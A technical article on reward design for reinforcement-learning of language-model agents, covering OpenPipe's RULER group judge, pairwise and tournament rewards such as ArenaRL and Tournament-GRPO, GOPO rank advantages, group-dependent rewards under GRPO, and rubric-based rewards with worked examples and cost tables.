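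Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, hosts a logged judge call that appears to come from RULER. The call belongs to a project for a 2025 workshop in London. According to its opening instructions, all the attempts had the same goal, which the judge must infer, and each attempt should get a score between 0 and 1. A list of grading standards follows, and then the numbered attempts. The list in this call has only one rule, which gives an attempt a higher reward the more evil it sounds and the longer its evil parts are. The rule was presumably a joke or a demonstration, but it shows how much a single sentence can change what an agent is rewarded for. Because it also rewards length, an agent trained on it would have an incentive to ramble.

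The system prompt affects the scores just as much. Daily Dose of Data Science's *How Top AI Labs Are Building RL Agents in 2026* runs RULER on three answers to a customer who asks about a refund policy. The agent has a retrieved passage that allows refunds within 30 days. One answer repeats the passage faithfully, one adds an invented store credit and telephone hotline, and one claims not to know. When the system prompt told the agent to use the passage to answer accurately, the judge gave these answers 0.97, 0.45 and 0.05. When the prompt instead told the agent to use only the passage and add nothing to it, the score for the answer with the invented details fell to 0.20.

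Under GRPO, the invented answer's advantage falls from −0.11 to −0.82, so the update goes from barely discouraging the answer to strongly discouraging it. The stricter prompt accounts for only part of this drop. The second group also contained a fourth answer, accurate but wordy, which scored 0.96 and raised the group's average. Without it, the new scores would give the invented answer an advantage of −0.52. Since the newsletter ran each version only once, even the drop in the invented answer's score from 0.45 to 0.20 could be partly due to chance or to the different set of answers in the group.

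The example still shows why a vague system prompt produces a vague reward. If the prompt only asks the inbox assistant to answer questions about email, the judge has to determine whether a wrong landing time is worse than "I couldn't find it". The developer can add that a wrong answer is worse, and the judge's scores will probably reflect that. But this instruction can't set an exact confidence threshold, as a numerical penalty can, because the judge still determines the gap between the scores.

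The system prompt also serves as both the agent's instructions and the definition of the reward. An edit that improves the agent's behaviour may therefore change the scoring in ways the developer did not intend. If the developer forgets a requirement, such as not quoting private messages from third parties, it is missing from both the instructions and the reward.

Writing good criteria therefore takes some trial and error. In *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Corbitt describes how his team works with customers on judge-based rewards in general. They write down what good and bad outputs look like and have the judge score a batch. The customer reads some of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs and points out the judge's mistakes, and the team edits the judge's prompt. They then train for perhaps 30 or 40 steps and check again, since training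 may expose a bias that the first batch did not reveal, such as a bias toward overlong answers. Corbitt says this usually takes three to eight short runs before a final run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

RULER still takes a good deal of human attention, but editing a sentence is much easier than debugging a hand-written scoring program. OpenPipe says RULER can cut implementation time by a factor of two to three, though its documentation gives no measurement to support this.

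### Why one judge reads the whole group

OpenPipe's main claim is that a language model can compare several solutions more easily than it can score one alone. The documentation cites no experiment for this, but the flight question shows why it is plausible. The other attempts can partly replace a reference answer. If the judge is given only attempt C, in which the assistant gave up, it has just an honest report of an empty search to score. If it is also given attempt A, the airline's confirmation in A's search results shows that C is wrong.

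They can also mislead the judge. If three attempts out of four open an outdated itinerary and report the old landing time, the correct answer is the odd one out. The judge may favor the majority's answer unless it compares the dates on the two messages.

The other reason for the design is that GRPO needs consistent scores only within a group. Suppose the judge's score for attempt $i$ has three parts:

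$$s_i=q_i+c_i+e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the attempt's real quality, $c_i$ is how generous the judge is in that call, and $e_i$ is any other error. If the judge scores each attempt in a separate call, $c_i$ may differ between attempts, so two equally good attempts could get 0.7 and 0.8, and GRPO would treat the difference as real. If the judge scores the whole group in one call and applies one standard throughout, every attempt has the same $c$, which cancels like any other constant added to a whole group.

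This supports part of Corbitt's claim at launch that relative scoring "sidesteps the calibration issues" of most judges. Relative scoring removes differences in generosity between calls, but not the errors $e_i$, such as a bias against one attempt's style or a failure to detect a wrong date. It also doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be.

The argument also depends on keeping the group in one prompt. A developer who wants groups of 16 cannot send the judge two batches of eight and pool the scores, because each call would have its own $c$. One whole batch might then look better than the other only because $c$ differed between the calls.

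### Scores without a fixed scale

With a hand-written reward, the average score roughly tracks the agent's progress over time. If the agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a rise in the average from 0.4 to 0.8 means that it now answers twice as many training questions correctly. RULER's average can't be read this way, because the judge scores each group separately and compares attempts only with others in the same group.

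Early in training, the judge might give 0.9 to an attempt that finds the landing time and 0.1 to one that gives up. A few hundred steps later, every attempt may find the time, and the judge may still spread the scores from 0.9 to 0.1, based on wording and wasted searches. The average would be 0.5 in both cases, so a flat curve does not show that training has stalled. The average might also rise, since the judge can give four good answers 0.9 each, but a rise could just mean that the judge has become more lenient.

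The same problem makes fixed cut-offs unreliable. A developer might keep every attempt that scores above 0.8 as an example for later training, but 0.8 may mark an excellent answer in one group and the least bad answer in another. To measure progress, the developer needs a standard outside the group, such as test questions with known answers. OpenPipe already has these for the inbox assistant. A developer who chose RULER because no such answers exist must write some, or compare the new model's attempts directly with those of an older version.

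Low scores across a whole group do not in themselves weaken GRPO's update, but they can be a sign that the judge and the agent have interpreted the task differently. When scores are low, OpenPipe recommends checking that the system prompt defines the task clearly and that the agent is attempting it.

### What a transcript cannot show

The refund example suits a judge well because the transcript includes the retrieved policy. The judge can compare each claim with the policy text and detect the invented hotline. But in many agent tasks, the facts that matter are not in the transcript.

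Suppose all four attempts at the flight question use poor search terms, find nothing and report that there is no such email. The judge has only these matching attempts to compare and no access to the inbox, so it cannot discover the airline's confirmation and may give the highest score to the most politely worded failure. ART·E's original reward would have compared each answer with the reference answer and marked all four as failures, though it might still have scored an admission of failure above a wrong answer.

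Actions pose the same problem. The judge can see that a tool reported success, but a tool that reports success too early will mislead it. ART lets developers add the result of a final-state check to RULER's score, which makes sense whenever a program can inspect the outcome.

### The order of the attempts

Language-model judges can favour an attempt because of its position in the list, regardless of its content. A reader of the launch thread asked whether OpenPipe did anything about this or expected the effect to average out. kcorbitt replied, "No, we don't do anything." He said the judge could in theory score each group several times in different orders, and that the effect would be easy to measure by comparing the average score at each position across many runs. He said he would add this to his list of experiments. As of June 2026, OpenPipe's documentation describes one judge call per group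 and doesn't mention shuffling or repeated judging.

The harm this does depends on how the attempts are ordered. Suppose four attempts are equally good and deserve 0.5 each, but the judge adds 0.1 to whichever comes first. The first attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so what the agent learns from this group depends only on position. If the order is random, each kind of behaviour comes first equally often over many groups, and the effect mostly cancels. The bias then adds noise that slows learning but doesn't push the agent in any particular direction.

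Position bias does more harm when the order depends on the attempts themselves. If a program lists attempts as they finish, quick ones come first, and a judge that favours the first position will teach the agent to finish quickly. Shuffling the attempts before judging prevents this and takes almost no effort. It also makes Corbitt's proposed measurement easier to interpret, because any difference between the average scores at different positions must then come from the judge or from chance.

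### Group size, judge and running cost

OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts per group, because very large groups can confuse the judge. The same documentation advises developers who see inconsistent rankings to increase the group size. These recommendations are compatible up to eight attempts but conflict beyond that. RULER therefore cannot use the groups of dozens of attempts that Bay and Yearick propose for hard tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, though its graded scores make such large groups less necessary.

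Developers can use any judge that works with LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many companies, as well as models running on the developer's own machine, through one interface. The documentation mostly uses o3 in its examples but says cheaper models such as Qwen3 32B often work well. If rankings are unstable, it suggests using a more capable judge or more specific criteria.

The cost depends mainly on how much text the judge reads. If a training step has $K$ groups of $N$ attempts, the judge reads about

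$$K\,(I+P+N\,U)$$

tokens, where $I$ is the length of its instructions, $P$ is the shared opening and $U$ is the part that differs in each attempt. ART·E's training used 48 attempts per step in groups of four, which makes 12 groups. The table assumes 200 tokens of instructions and a shared opening of 1,000 tokens. These lengths, and those of the attempts, are illustrative.

| Groups | Attempts per group | Tokens per attempt | Input per judge call | Input per training step |
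|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3,000 | 13,200 | 158,400 |
| 6 | 8 | 3,000 | 25,200 | 151,200 |
| 12 | 8 | 3,000 | 25,200 | 302,400 |
| 12 | 4 | 30,000 | 121,200 | 1,454,400 |

At $1 per million input tokens, the set-up in the first row would cost about 16 cents per step, or $79 for 500 steps. OpenPipe paid about that much for the GPU time in one ART·E run. At 60 tokens per attempt, the judge's replies would add roughly 3,000 tokens per step, and more if the judge reasons at length before answering. RULER reads about 11 times as much as a judge that reads only a question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, which might need 300 tokens per attempt, or 14,400 per step.

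Smaller groups, which OpenPipe suggests as one way to cut costs, help only if the number of groups stays the same. In the table, 48 attempts cost nearly the same in groups of four as in groups of eight. The groups of four cost slightly more because the judge reads the shared opening more often. Removing the repeated openings within each group saves 36,000 tokens per step in the first row but little in the last row, where nearly all the text differs between attempts.

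RULER also caches the judge's replies on disk, so a repeated request costs nothing. This helps when a developer reruns saved attempts while fixing another part of the program, but it hardly helps during training, when almost every group is new. Caching can also hide noise in the judge's scores, because a developer who scores one group twice to check whether the scores are consistent may get the stored reply back.

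A judge call can fail, for example because the provider's service is down. For production use, OpenPipe recommends a setting that drops the affected group and lets training continue. Losing a few groups at random does little harm. But if calls fail because the transcripts are too long for the judge, the dropped groups will be those with the longest attempts, which often come from the hardest tasks. The agent would then learn nothing from those groups, and no error would stop the run. Counting the dropped groups and checking the length of their attempts would help detect this problem.

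### How developers can use RULER now

RULER remains part of *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, which is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, and scoring a group takes one line of code. Developers with their own GPUs pay only for the judge, or for the computing power to run one. The current email notebook trains Qwen 3.6 27B with RULER. Another notebook, AutoRL, also uses a language model to generate the practice tasks, which works because RULER doesn't need the tasks to come with answers. The developer then supplies little more than a task description, so any vagueness in it affects both the practice tasks and the scoring.

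CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, bought OpenPipe in 2025, and RULER is now also available through a hosted service, W&B Training. The developer's program and data stay on the developer's machine, and the service supplies the GPUs. As of May 2026, Weights & Biases' *Usage information and limits* listed charges for running the model and storing trained versions, but not for training, which was free during a public preview.

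Weights & Biases' *Introducing Serverless RL* says the company eventually wants models to learn continuously from experience, as a new colleague does. RULER is hard to use for this because it needs several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and a real conversation with a customer happens only once. To train an agent on that conversation, a developer has to recreate the situation and run the agent through it several times. This requirement comes from GRPO, and Latent Space's October 2025 interview *Why RL Won* reports that Corbitt thinks GRPO may be a dead end for this reason.

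## Pairwise comparisons and tournaments

RULER sends a whole group of attempts to the judge in one prompt. A pairwise judge reads only two attempts at a time, so its prompts don't get longer as the group grows. A program then turns the outcomes into rewards. The simplest reward is the win rate. Suppose the judge compares every pair of the three flight attempts, A beats the other two, and B beats C. Their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

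The number of judge calls grows quickly when every pair is compared, because $N$ attempts form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge reads each pair in both orders. A single-elimination tournament needs only 7 matches, since each match removes one attempt until one remains. RULER needs 1 call, which contains all eight attempts. At 3,000 tokens per attempt, the judge reads 336,000 tokens of attempts when comparing every pair in both orders, 42,000 in a tournament with one order per match or 84,000 with both, and 24,000 with RULER.

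### Why ArenaRL compares attempts

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tournament reward developed at Alibaba for agents that plan trips or write research reports. Such tasks have no single correct answer, so developers often have a judge score each attempt alone. The team argues that these pointwise scores become less useful as the agent improves, because the attempts grow more alike and the judge puts them all in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The judge's score for the same attempt also varies from call to call, and in one group from training it varied about as much as the scores of different attempts did. When GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, it magnifies this noise.

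One group is weak evidence of how often this happens, and ranking the attempts does not by itself remove the problem. A full ranking of eight attempts always produces the advantages ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, even if all eight are equally good and their order is random. ArenaRL therefore helps only if a judge can tell two similar attempts apart more reliably when it reads them side by side than when it reads them separately.

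ArenaRL's judge reads the user's request and the reasoning, tool calls and final answer from each of two attempts. Its rubric covers the logic of the reasoning, the precision of the tool calls and the reliability of the answer. ArenaRL does not list the tools' replies among the judge's inputs. Without them, a judge could not check a hotel price in an itinerary against the price the search returned.

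The judge scores both attempts in a pair, then scores them again in the opposite order. The software adds the two scores for each attempt. If the judge always adds 0.1 to whichever attempt comes first, each attempt gets the extra 0.1 once, so the difference between their totals doesn't change. Random errors remain, though adding two scores averages out some of them.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the two orders differently. Its judge compares two replies from a role-playing model and only picks a winner. If the winner changes when the order is swapped, the software treats the pair as a tie and leaves both replies out of the update. This discards the close comparisons, where position is most likely to decide the outcome. The method also splits the group into random pairs, so eight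 replies need only 8 judge calls. But the reward then depends heavily on the random pairing, since a good reply paired with a better one gets the same penalty as a bad reply.

### Five kinds of tournament

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of ranking a group of eight attempts. They trained an agent with each method and tested it on Open-Travel, their set of 250 trip-planning requests. An agent's score is the percentage of decided comparisons in which evaluation judges preferred its work to a reference attempt by a stronger commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the agent scored 16.4%.

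| Design | How it ranks the attempts | Comparisons | Calls in both orders | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Compares each attempt with one reference attempt | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Pairs attempts with equal records for three rounds | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Removes an attempt after two losses | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Seeds the attempts, then removes each after one loss | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
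| Round robin | Compares every pair | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

The team chose seeded single elimination. The agent first makes an anchor attempt, always picking its most probable next token instead of sampling randomly. The judge compares the other seven attempts with this anchor, and the resulting scores decide the seeding. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, and so on, which makes strong attempts less likely to eliminate each other early. An attempt's final rank depends on how far it advances, with accumulated scores breaking ties between attempts eliminated in the same round. The best attempt gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them.

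Seeding doubles the number of comparisons from 7 to 14, and its benefit is less certain than it looks in the table. A win rate near 30% on 250 requests has a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the test is too imprecise to separate the top three designs. Seeded elimination beat the round robin on two of the five kinds of request. The team takes this as a sign that seeding filters out noise, but chance could explain it equally well.

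### ArenaRL against pointwise GRPO

For the main comparison, the team first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on demonstrations and then applied different kinds of reinforcement learning. They tested the agents on Open-Travel, public writing benchmarks, and 100 "deep research" tasks, which require many web searches and a written report. The deep-research win rates cover only the tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer.

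| Training | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Valid research answers | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| Pointwise GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

On the research tasks, pointwise GRPO did worse than its win rate suggests. It gave valid answers to only 17 tasks and won about a quarter of those. That is about 4% of all tasks, compared with about 64% for ArenaRL. Most of the invalid answers came from attempts that exceeded the model's context window.

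These gaps are large, but the methods differ in more than pairwise comparison. Both used Qwen3-Max as the judge with the same rubrics, but the pointwise judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. ArenaRL also needed 60 judge calls for each group of 16 travel-agent attempts, two for each of 30 comparisons, whereas scoring each attempt once takes 16 calls. A pointwise judge that read the whole attempt and averaged several scores would have been a stronger baseline.

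ArenaRL's travel win rate also rose with group size, from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Even groups of two beat pointwise GRPO, though by a smaller margin than in the main result.

Qwen3-Max was also one of the two evaluation judges, so part of ArenaRL's lead may reflect that model's preferences. The other judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and the reported win rates average the results from both. The team found that the automatic verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time, so a 25-point gap is unlikely to come from the judge's preferences alone.

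In another test, the team skipped the demonstrations and trained Qwen3-8B directly on the travel tasks. On requests to find nearby places, the model's score rose from 0 to 71% after 160 steps. Like RULER's graded scores, a ranking lets GRPO reinforce the better attempts even when all of them are poor.

### Repeating the tournament

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its trained agents all used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same judge and the same training data, and made eight attempts at each research question. They differed only in how the software turned the judge's feedback into rewards.

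Their software pairs the eight attempts at random, and the winner of each pair earns a point and advances. After one tournament, four attempts have 0 points, two have 1, the runner-up has 2 and the champion has 3. If the two best attempts meet in the first round, one of them gets 0 points, the same as the worst attempt. The software therefore repeats the tournament with new pairings and adds up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In another version, the judge reads four attempts at a time and picks two to advance.

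The agents were then tested on Deep Research Bench, a public set of research tasks. The untrained model scored 32.1. The other scores below are for agents after 1,100 training steps.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| One overall score per attempt, GRPO | 32.1 |
| Separate scores for each rubric item, GRPO | 41.2 |
| Separate scores for each rubric item, GDPO | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs, GRPO | 50.6 |
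| Tournaments, best of ten settings | 55.1 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 51.8 |

The average in the last row is calculated from the published scores. On that average, the tournament leads the plain win rate by about 1 point, while Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.5 points for their best setting. Choosing the best of ten settings favours the tournament, particularly because the scores vary erratically. With four attempts per match, the agent scored 53.6 after training with two repeats, 46.0 with three and 55.1 with eight. More repeats should make the ranking steadier, so the drop of nearly 8 points between two repeats and three probably reflects variation between training runs.

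The advantage over pointwise GRPO is much more convincing, since even the worst tournament setting beat both pointwise versions. But GDPO, a GRPO variant that normalises the scores for each rubric item separately before combining them, matched the pairwise win rate while using pointwise scores. Some of the trouble with pointwise rewards may therefore come from how the scores are combined.

The best tournament settings also required many calls. One tournament of pairs takes 7 calls, so the four repeats that scored 55.0 took 28, as many as comparing every pair once. With four attempts per match, a tournament takes 3 calls, and eight repeats take 24. Those 24 calls include 96 attempts in total, compared with 56 for comparing every pair in one order.

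### Credit for individual steps

All the tournaments so far give one reward to a whole attempt, so GRPO reinforces a winner's useless searches along with its useful ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, keep ArenaRL's seeded tournament and have the judge also name the steps that won each match. The advantage of step $k$ in attempt $i$ becomes

$$A_i^k=A_i+\max(A_i,0)\,g_i^k$$

where $A_i$ is the attempt's ordinary advantage and $g_i^k$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the judge credited that step. Later rounds count for more, because the attempt beat stronger opponents in them. Suppose the three rounds of an eight-attempt tournament have weights of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45 (illustrative values). The champion's advantage is 1.53. A search that the judge names in all three rounds gets twice that, 3.06, while one it names only in the final gets 2.21. A step that the judge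 never names keeps 1.53, so ArenaFlow still reinforces useless steps in a winning attempt, only less strongly than the decisive ones. It also does nothing for a good step in an attempt with a negative advantage.

The judge also extracts strategies from the attempts it compares. ArenaFlow merges those from the champion's matches into a shared memory and inserts relevant ones into the agent's instructions on later tasks. A strategy gains value when the judge finds that a winning attempt used it, and after enough trials ArenaFlow stops retrieving strategies with negative value. Zhang and colleagues compare ArenaFlow with ArenaRL, pointwise GRPO and other methods on Open-Travel, Deep Research Bench and ArenaRL's own research tasks. All the reinforcement-learning methods use the same starting model and judge.

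### Ranks in place of scores

A developer can also get rankings without any comparisons, by sorting scores that already exist. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Such training teaches the network mainly which reply is better, they argue, so its ordering is more reliable than the size of the differences between its scores. In a group of $G$, GOPO gives the reply ranked $\rho$ the advantage

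$$2-\frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}$$

so the best reply always gets 2 and the worst −2. This prevents one wildly inflated score from dominating the group, but it also discards real differences in quality.

| Scores | GRPO's advantages | GOPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.10 | 0.61, 0.58, 0.55, −1.73 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 | 1.39, 0.38, −0.46, −1.31 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
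| 0.90, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.61 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |

In the top row, GOPO makes a good reply less likely because two others scored a hundredth or two higher. In the bottom row, it reinforces a bad reply for being slightly better than two others. ArenaRL's ranks have the same effect. If the scores are trustworthy, GRPO's advantages are better in both cases. If the small differences are noise, GOPO still reinforces or penalizes replies because of them, and these errors average out only over many groups.

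Choi and colleagues tested GOPO on single replies, such as summaries of Reddit posts, not on agents. With Qwen3-8B, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and a judge preferred its summaries from that step to the finished GRPO model's 52% of the time. GOPO may be faster partly because its updates are larger. By the team's formula, the random part of its gradient has a mean square about 1.7 times GRPO's in groups of eight, and the policy drifts from its starting point faster.

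### When an attempt's reward depends on the others

An attempt's win rate depends on its opponents, which breaks an assumption behind GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean normally reduces noise without changing the direction of the update on average, because an attempt has no effect on the rewards of the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens when it does have an effect. Their basic result is for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the average reward that attempt $y$ can expect, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total that the other attempts can expect when $y$ is in their group. In groups of $K$, GRPO on average favours attempts with a high value of

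$$\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$ and has no effect. The update would have to add $\text{ext}(y)$ in full to raise the group's average reward. GRPO instead subtracts part of it, which penalises an attempt that raises the others' rewards and favours one that lowers them.

Each attempt is in effect a player in a game, and its payoff is its own reward minus the average reward of the others, so the payoffs always sum to zero. Training can settle only at equilibria of this game, where every attempt that the policy still makes does equally well against opponents drawn from the same policy. A policy at equilibrium does not necessarily have the highest average reward.

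The problem is clearest with a bonus for variety in a group of two. Suppose two answers each have quality 0.8, and the developer adds 1 to both rewards for differing. Both rewards are 1.8 if the answers differ and 0.8 if they are the same, so GRPO's advantages are zero either way. If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.8, the advantages are 0.05 and −0.05 with or without the bonus. The bonus therefore has no effect on training, however large it is, and the model converges on its single best answer. GRPO gives such a bonus a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight, and the share never reaches a half, however large the group.

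Gao and colleagues confirmed this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. The reward penalised answers that matched others in the group, so that the model would not always give the majority's answer. With groups of two, GRPO still made the model always give the majority's answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected version, Team-GRPO, credits each attempt with what it adds to the whole group's reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08.

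### Which rewards this affects

Win rates are a special case because their total within a group is fixed. In a group of two, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so the average is always 0.5 and training cannot raise it. GRPO instead makes the policy produce more attempts that beat its current ones. If the judge's preferences are consistent, this leads towards the attempts it ranks highest, which is what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues therefore classify win-rate rewards as harmless on their own. Team-GRPO would be a mistake here because no attempt can change the total, so the learning signal would average out to zero.

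A judge's preferences may also form a cycle. It might prefer itinerary A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is less rushed, and C to A because C has better sights. Then no itinerary is best, and training can shift from one to another without making progress.

The same reasoning should apply to GOPO and to the points in Tournament-GRPO, whose totals are also fixed, though Gao and colleagues analyse neither. It applies less exactly to ArenaRL and ArenaFlow because, although their ranks also have a fixed total, the proof assumes that every attempt is drawn at random from the policy, and the anchor is not.

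Whether RULER's reward is ordinary or partly relative depends on how the judge scores. If the judge gives each attempt the score it would get regardless of the other attempts, the reward is ordinary and GRPO raises its average. If the judge spreads the scores to separate the attempts in the group, the reward is partly relative and works more like a win rate. A developer who adds a line to RULER's rubric asking for answers that differ from one another would run into the full problem, because GRPO would discount the variety in every group. Correcting this with Team-GRPO would take one extra judge call per attempt, or nine calls in total for a group of eight.

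Cao and colleagues do add a variety bonus to their pairwise reward, so the theory applies to that part of their method, but the fractions above don't apply exactly because of how they rescale the bonus. They still report about 30% more distinct clusters of replies per group than with plain GRPO, which has no such bonus. A discounted bonus can evidently still help in larger groups, but it probably helps less than you would expect from its weight in the reward.

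## Rubrics generated and applied by language models

A rubric splits the broad question of whether an attempt is good into narrow questions that the judge can answer one at a time. For the flight question, the criteria might be that the answer gives the landing time from the airline's latest message, names the right day and leaves out the rest of the itinerary. RULER's default rubric is the same for every task, but in the methods below, a language model writes a separate list of criteria for each task. Most of the evidence comes from models that write a single answer. The main test on a multi-step agent is DR Tulu, which searches the web before it answers.

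### From one question to a list of criteria

For *Rubrics as Rewards* (Scale AI, ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. For each question, the model read the reference answer, wrote a list of criteria (7.5 on average), and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid). Each criterion should contain the facts a judge needs to check it without outside knowledge.

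One question describes a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of charged particles) as the full correction but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The table uses four of the seven criteria in the published rubric, with the team's weights for their labels. The three attempts are invented. A does nearly everything right, B recommends the full 780 mEq, and C recommends 150 mEq without explaining why.

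| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The rewards come from what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. The judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as 1 or 0, and a program calculates the weighted share that the attempt has met:

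$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights add up to 3, of which attempt A earns 2.7, B 1.3 and C 1.0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 1.39, −0.49 and −0.90, so it discourages C, which gives the correct dose without an explanation, more strongly than B, which gives a dose five times too high. A weighted sum lets an attempt make up for a serious error by meeting lesser criteria. To put C ahead of B, the developer would have to give the dose a weight above 1.3 or make it a gate, so that a wrong dose earns nothing, as invalid output did in the extraction task.

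In implicit aggregation, the judge instead reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the attempt one score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. This lets the judge treat the overdose as decisive. If it gives the three attempts 9, 2 and 5, their advantages are 1.28, −1.16 and −0.12. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, but can't see how the judge combined the criteria.

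Explicit aggregation also takes more compute if the judge marks each criterion in a separate call. The team sampled 16 attempts per question, so grading one question with an average rubric would take about 120 calls, compared with 16 for implicit aggregation.

Under standard GRPO, dividing by the total weight has no effect on training, because it rescales every reward in the group equally. It does matter under Dr. GRPO, where questions with longer rubrics would otherwise produce larger updates. A criterion that every attempt meets, or that every attempt fails, also has no effect on training, so a long rubric may contain only a few criteria that do.

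### How much the rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their main baseline was direct Likert scoring, in which the judge is given only the question and answer and scores the answer from 1 to 10. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard multiple-choice questions.

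Implicit aggregation did best overall. The largest relative gains over direct scoring were 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. A 31% relative gain would raise a score of 24 to about 31. HealthBench somewhat favours rubric-based training because it also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is harder to attribute to bias in the judge.

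Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correct information. The rubrics' lead was also much smaller over a judge that compared the answer with the reference and gave one overall score. A further experiment, which took both training and test questions from HealthBench, helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

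| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points. Giving it a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points when the rubric was written without the reference answer, and by 12 when it was written with it. The 0.3-point difference between the first two results, on 1,000 test questions, could easily be chance, although the team concludes that even its weakest rubric method clearly beat scoring against a reference.

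The generated rubrics matched the human-written ones, even though the test also used human-written criteria. This suggests that a model can write a rubric once it has a good reference answer, but someone with expertise still has to supply that answer. In the larger datasets, reference answers were used in place of expert supervision, and some may have come from stronger language models.

Without reference answers, the choice of model to write the rubrics changed the score by at most 2.3 percentage points. The score was 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o, 32.7% with rubrics by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 31.9% with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

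Rubrics also helped weaker judges. Policies trained with judges of different sizes had final scores of 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without them. The improvement was largest with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters. A developer who has good rubrics can probably use a cheaper judge.

Rubrics may help even when a program can check the final answer, because that check ignores the reasoning. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues report average improvements of 7.0% in mathematics and 8.4% in chemistry over training with checkable rewards alone. Their method also uses the rubrics to guide the model towards better attempts, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the reward.

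### Letting the judge read the source

Gunjal and colleagues' judge sees criteria drawn from the reference answer, but not the answer itself. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give the judge the source passage along with the criteria. They started with roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions about them, each with a passage and 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sees only the question when it answers. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the answer together with the passage and the rubric.

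The same arrangement could fix a problem with RULER, whose judge can't tell when four searches have all missed an email. OpenPipe generated each of ART·E's questions from particular emails, so a judge could read those emails while the agent still had to find them.

Bhattarai and colleagues also explain why several marks might be more reliable than one. Suppose the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$. The error in the combined reward then has variance

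$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

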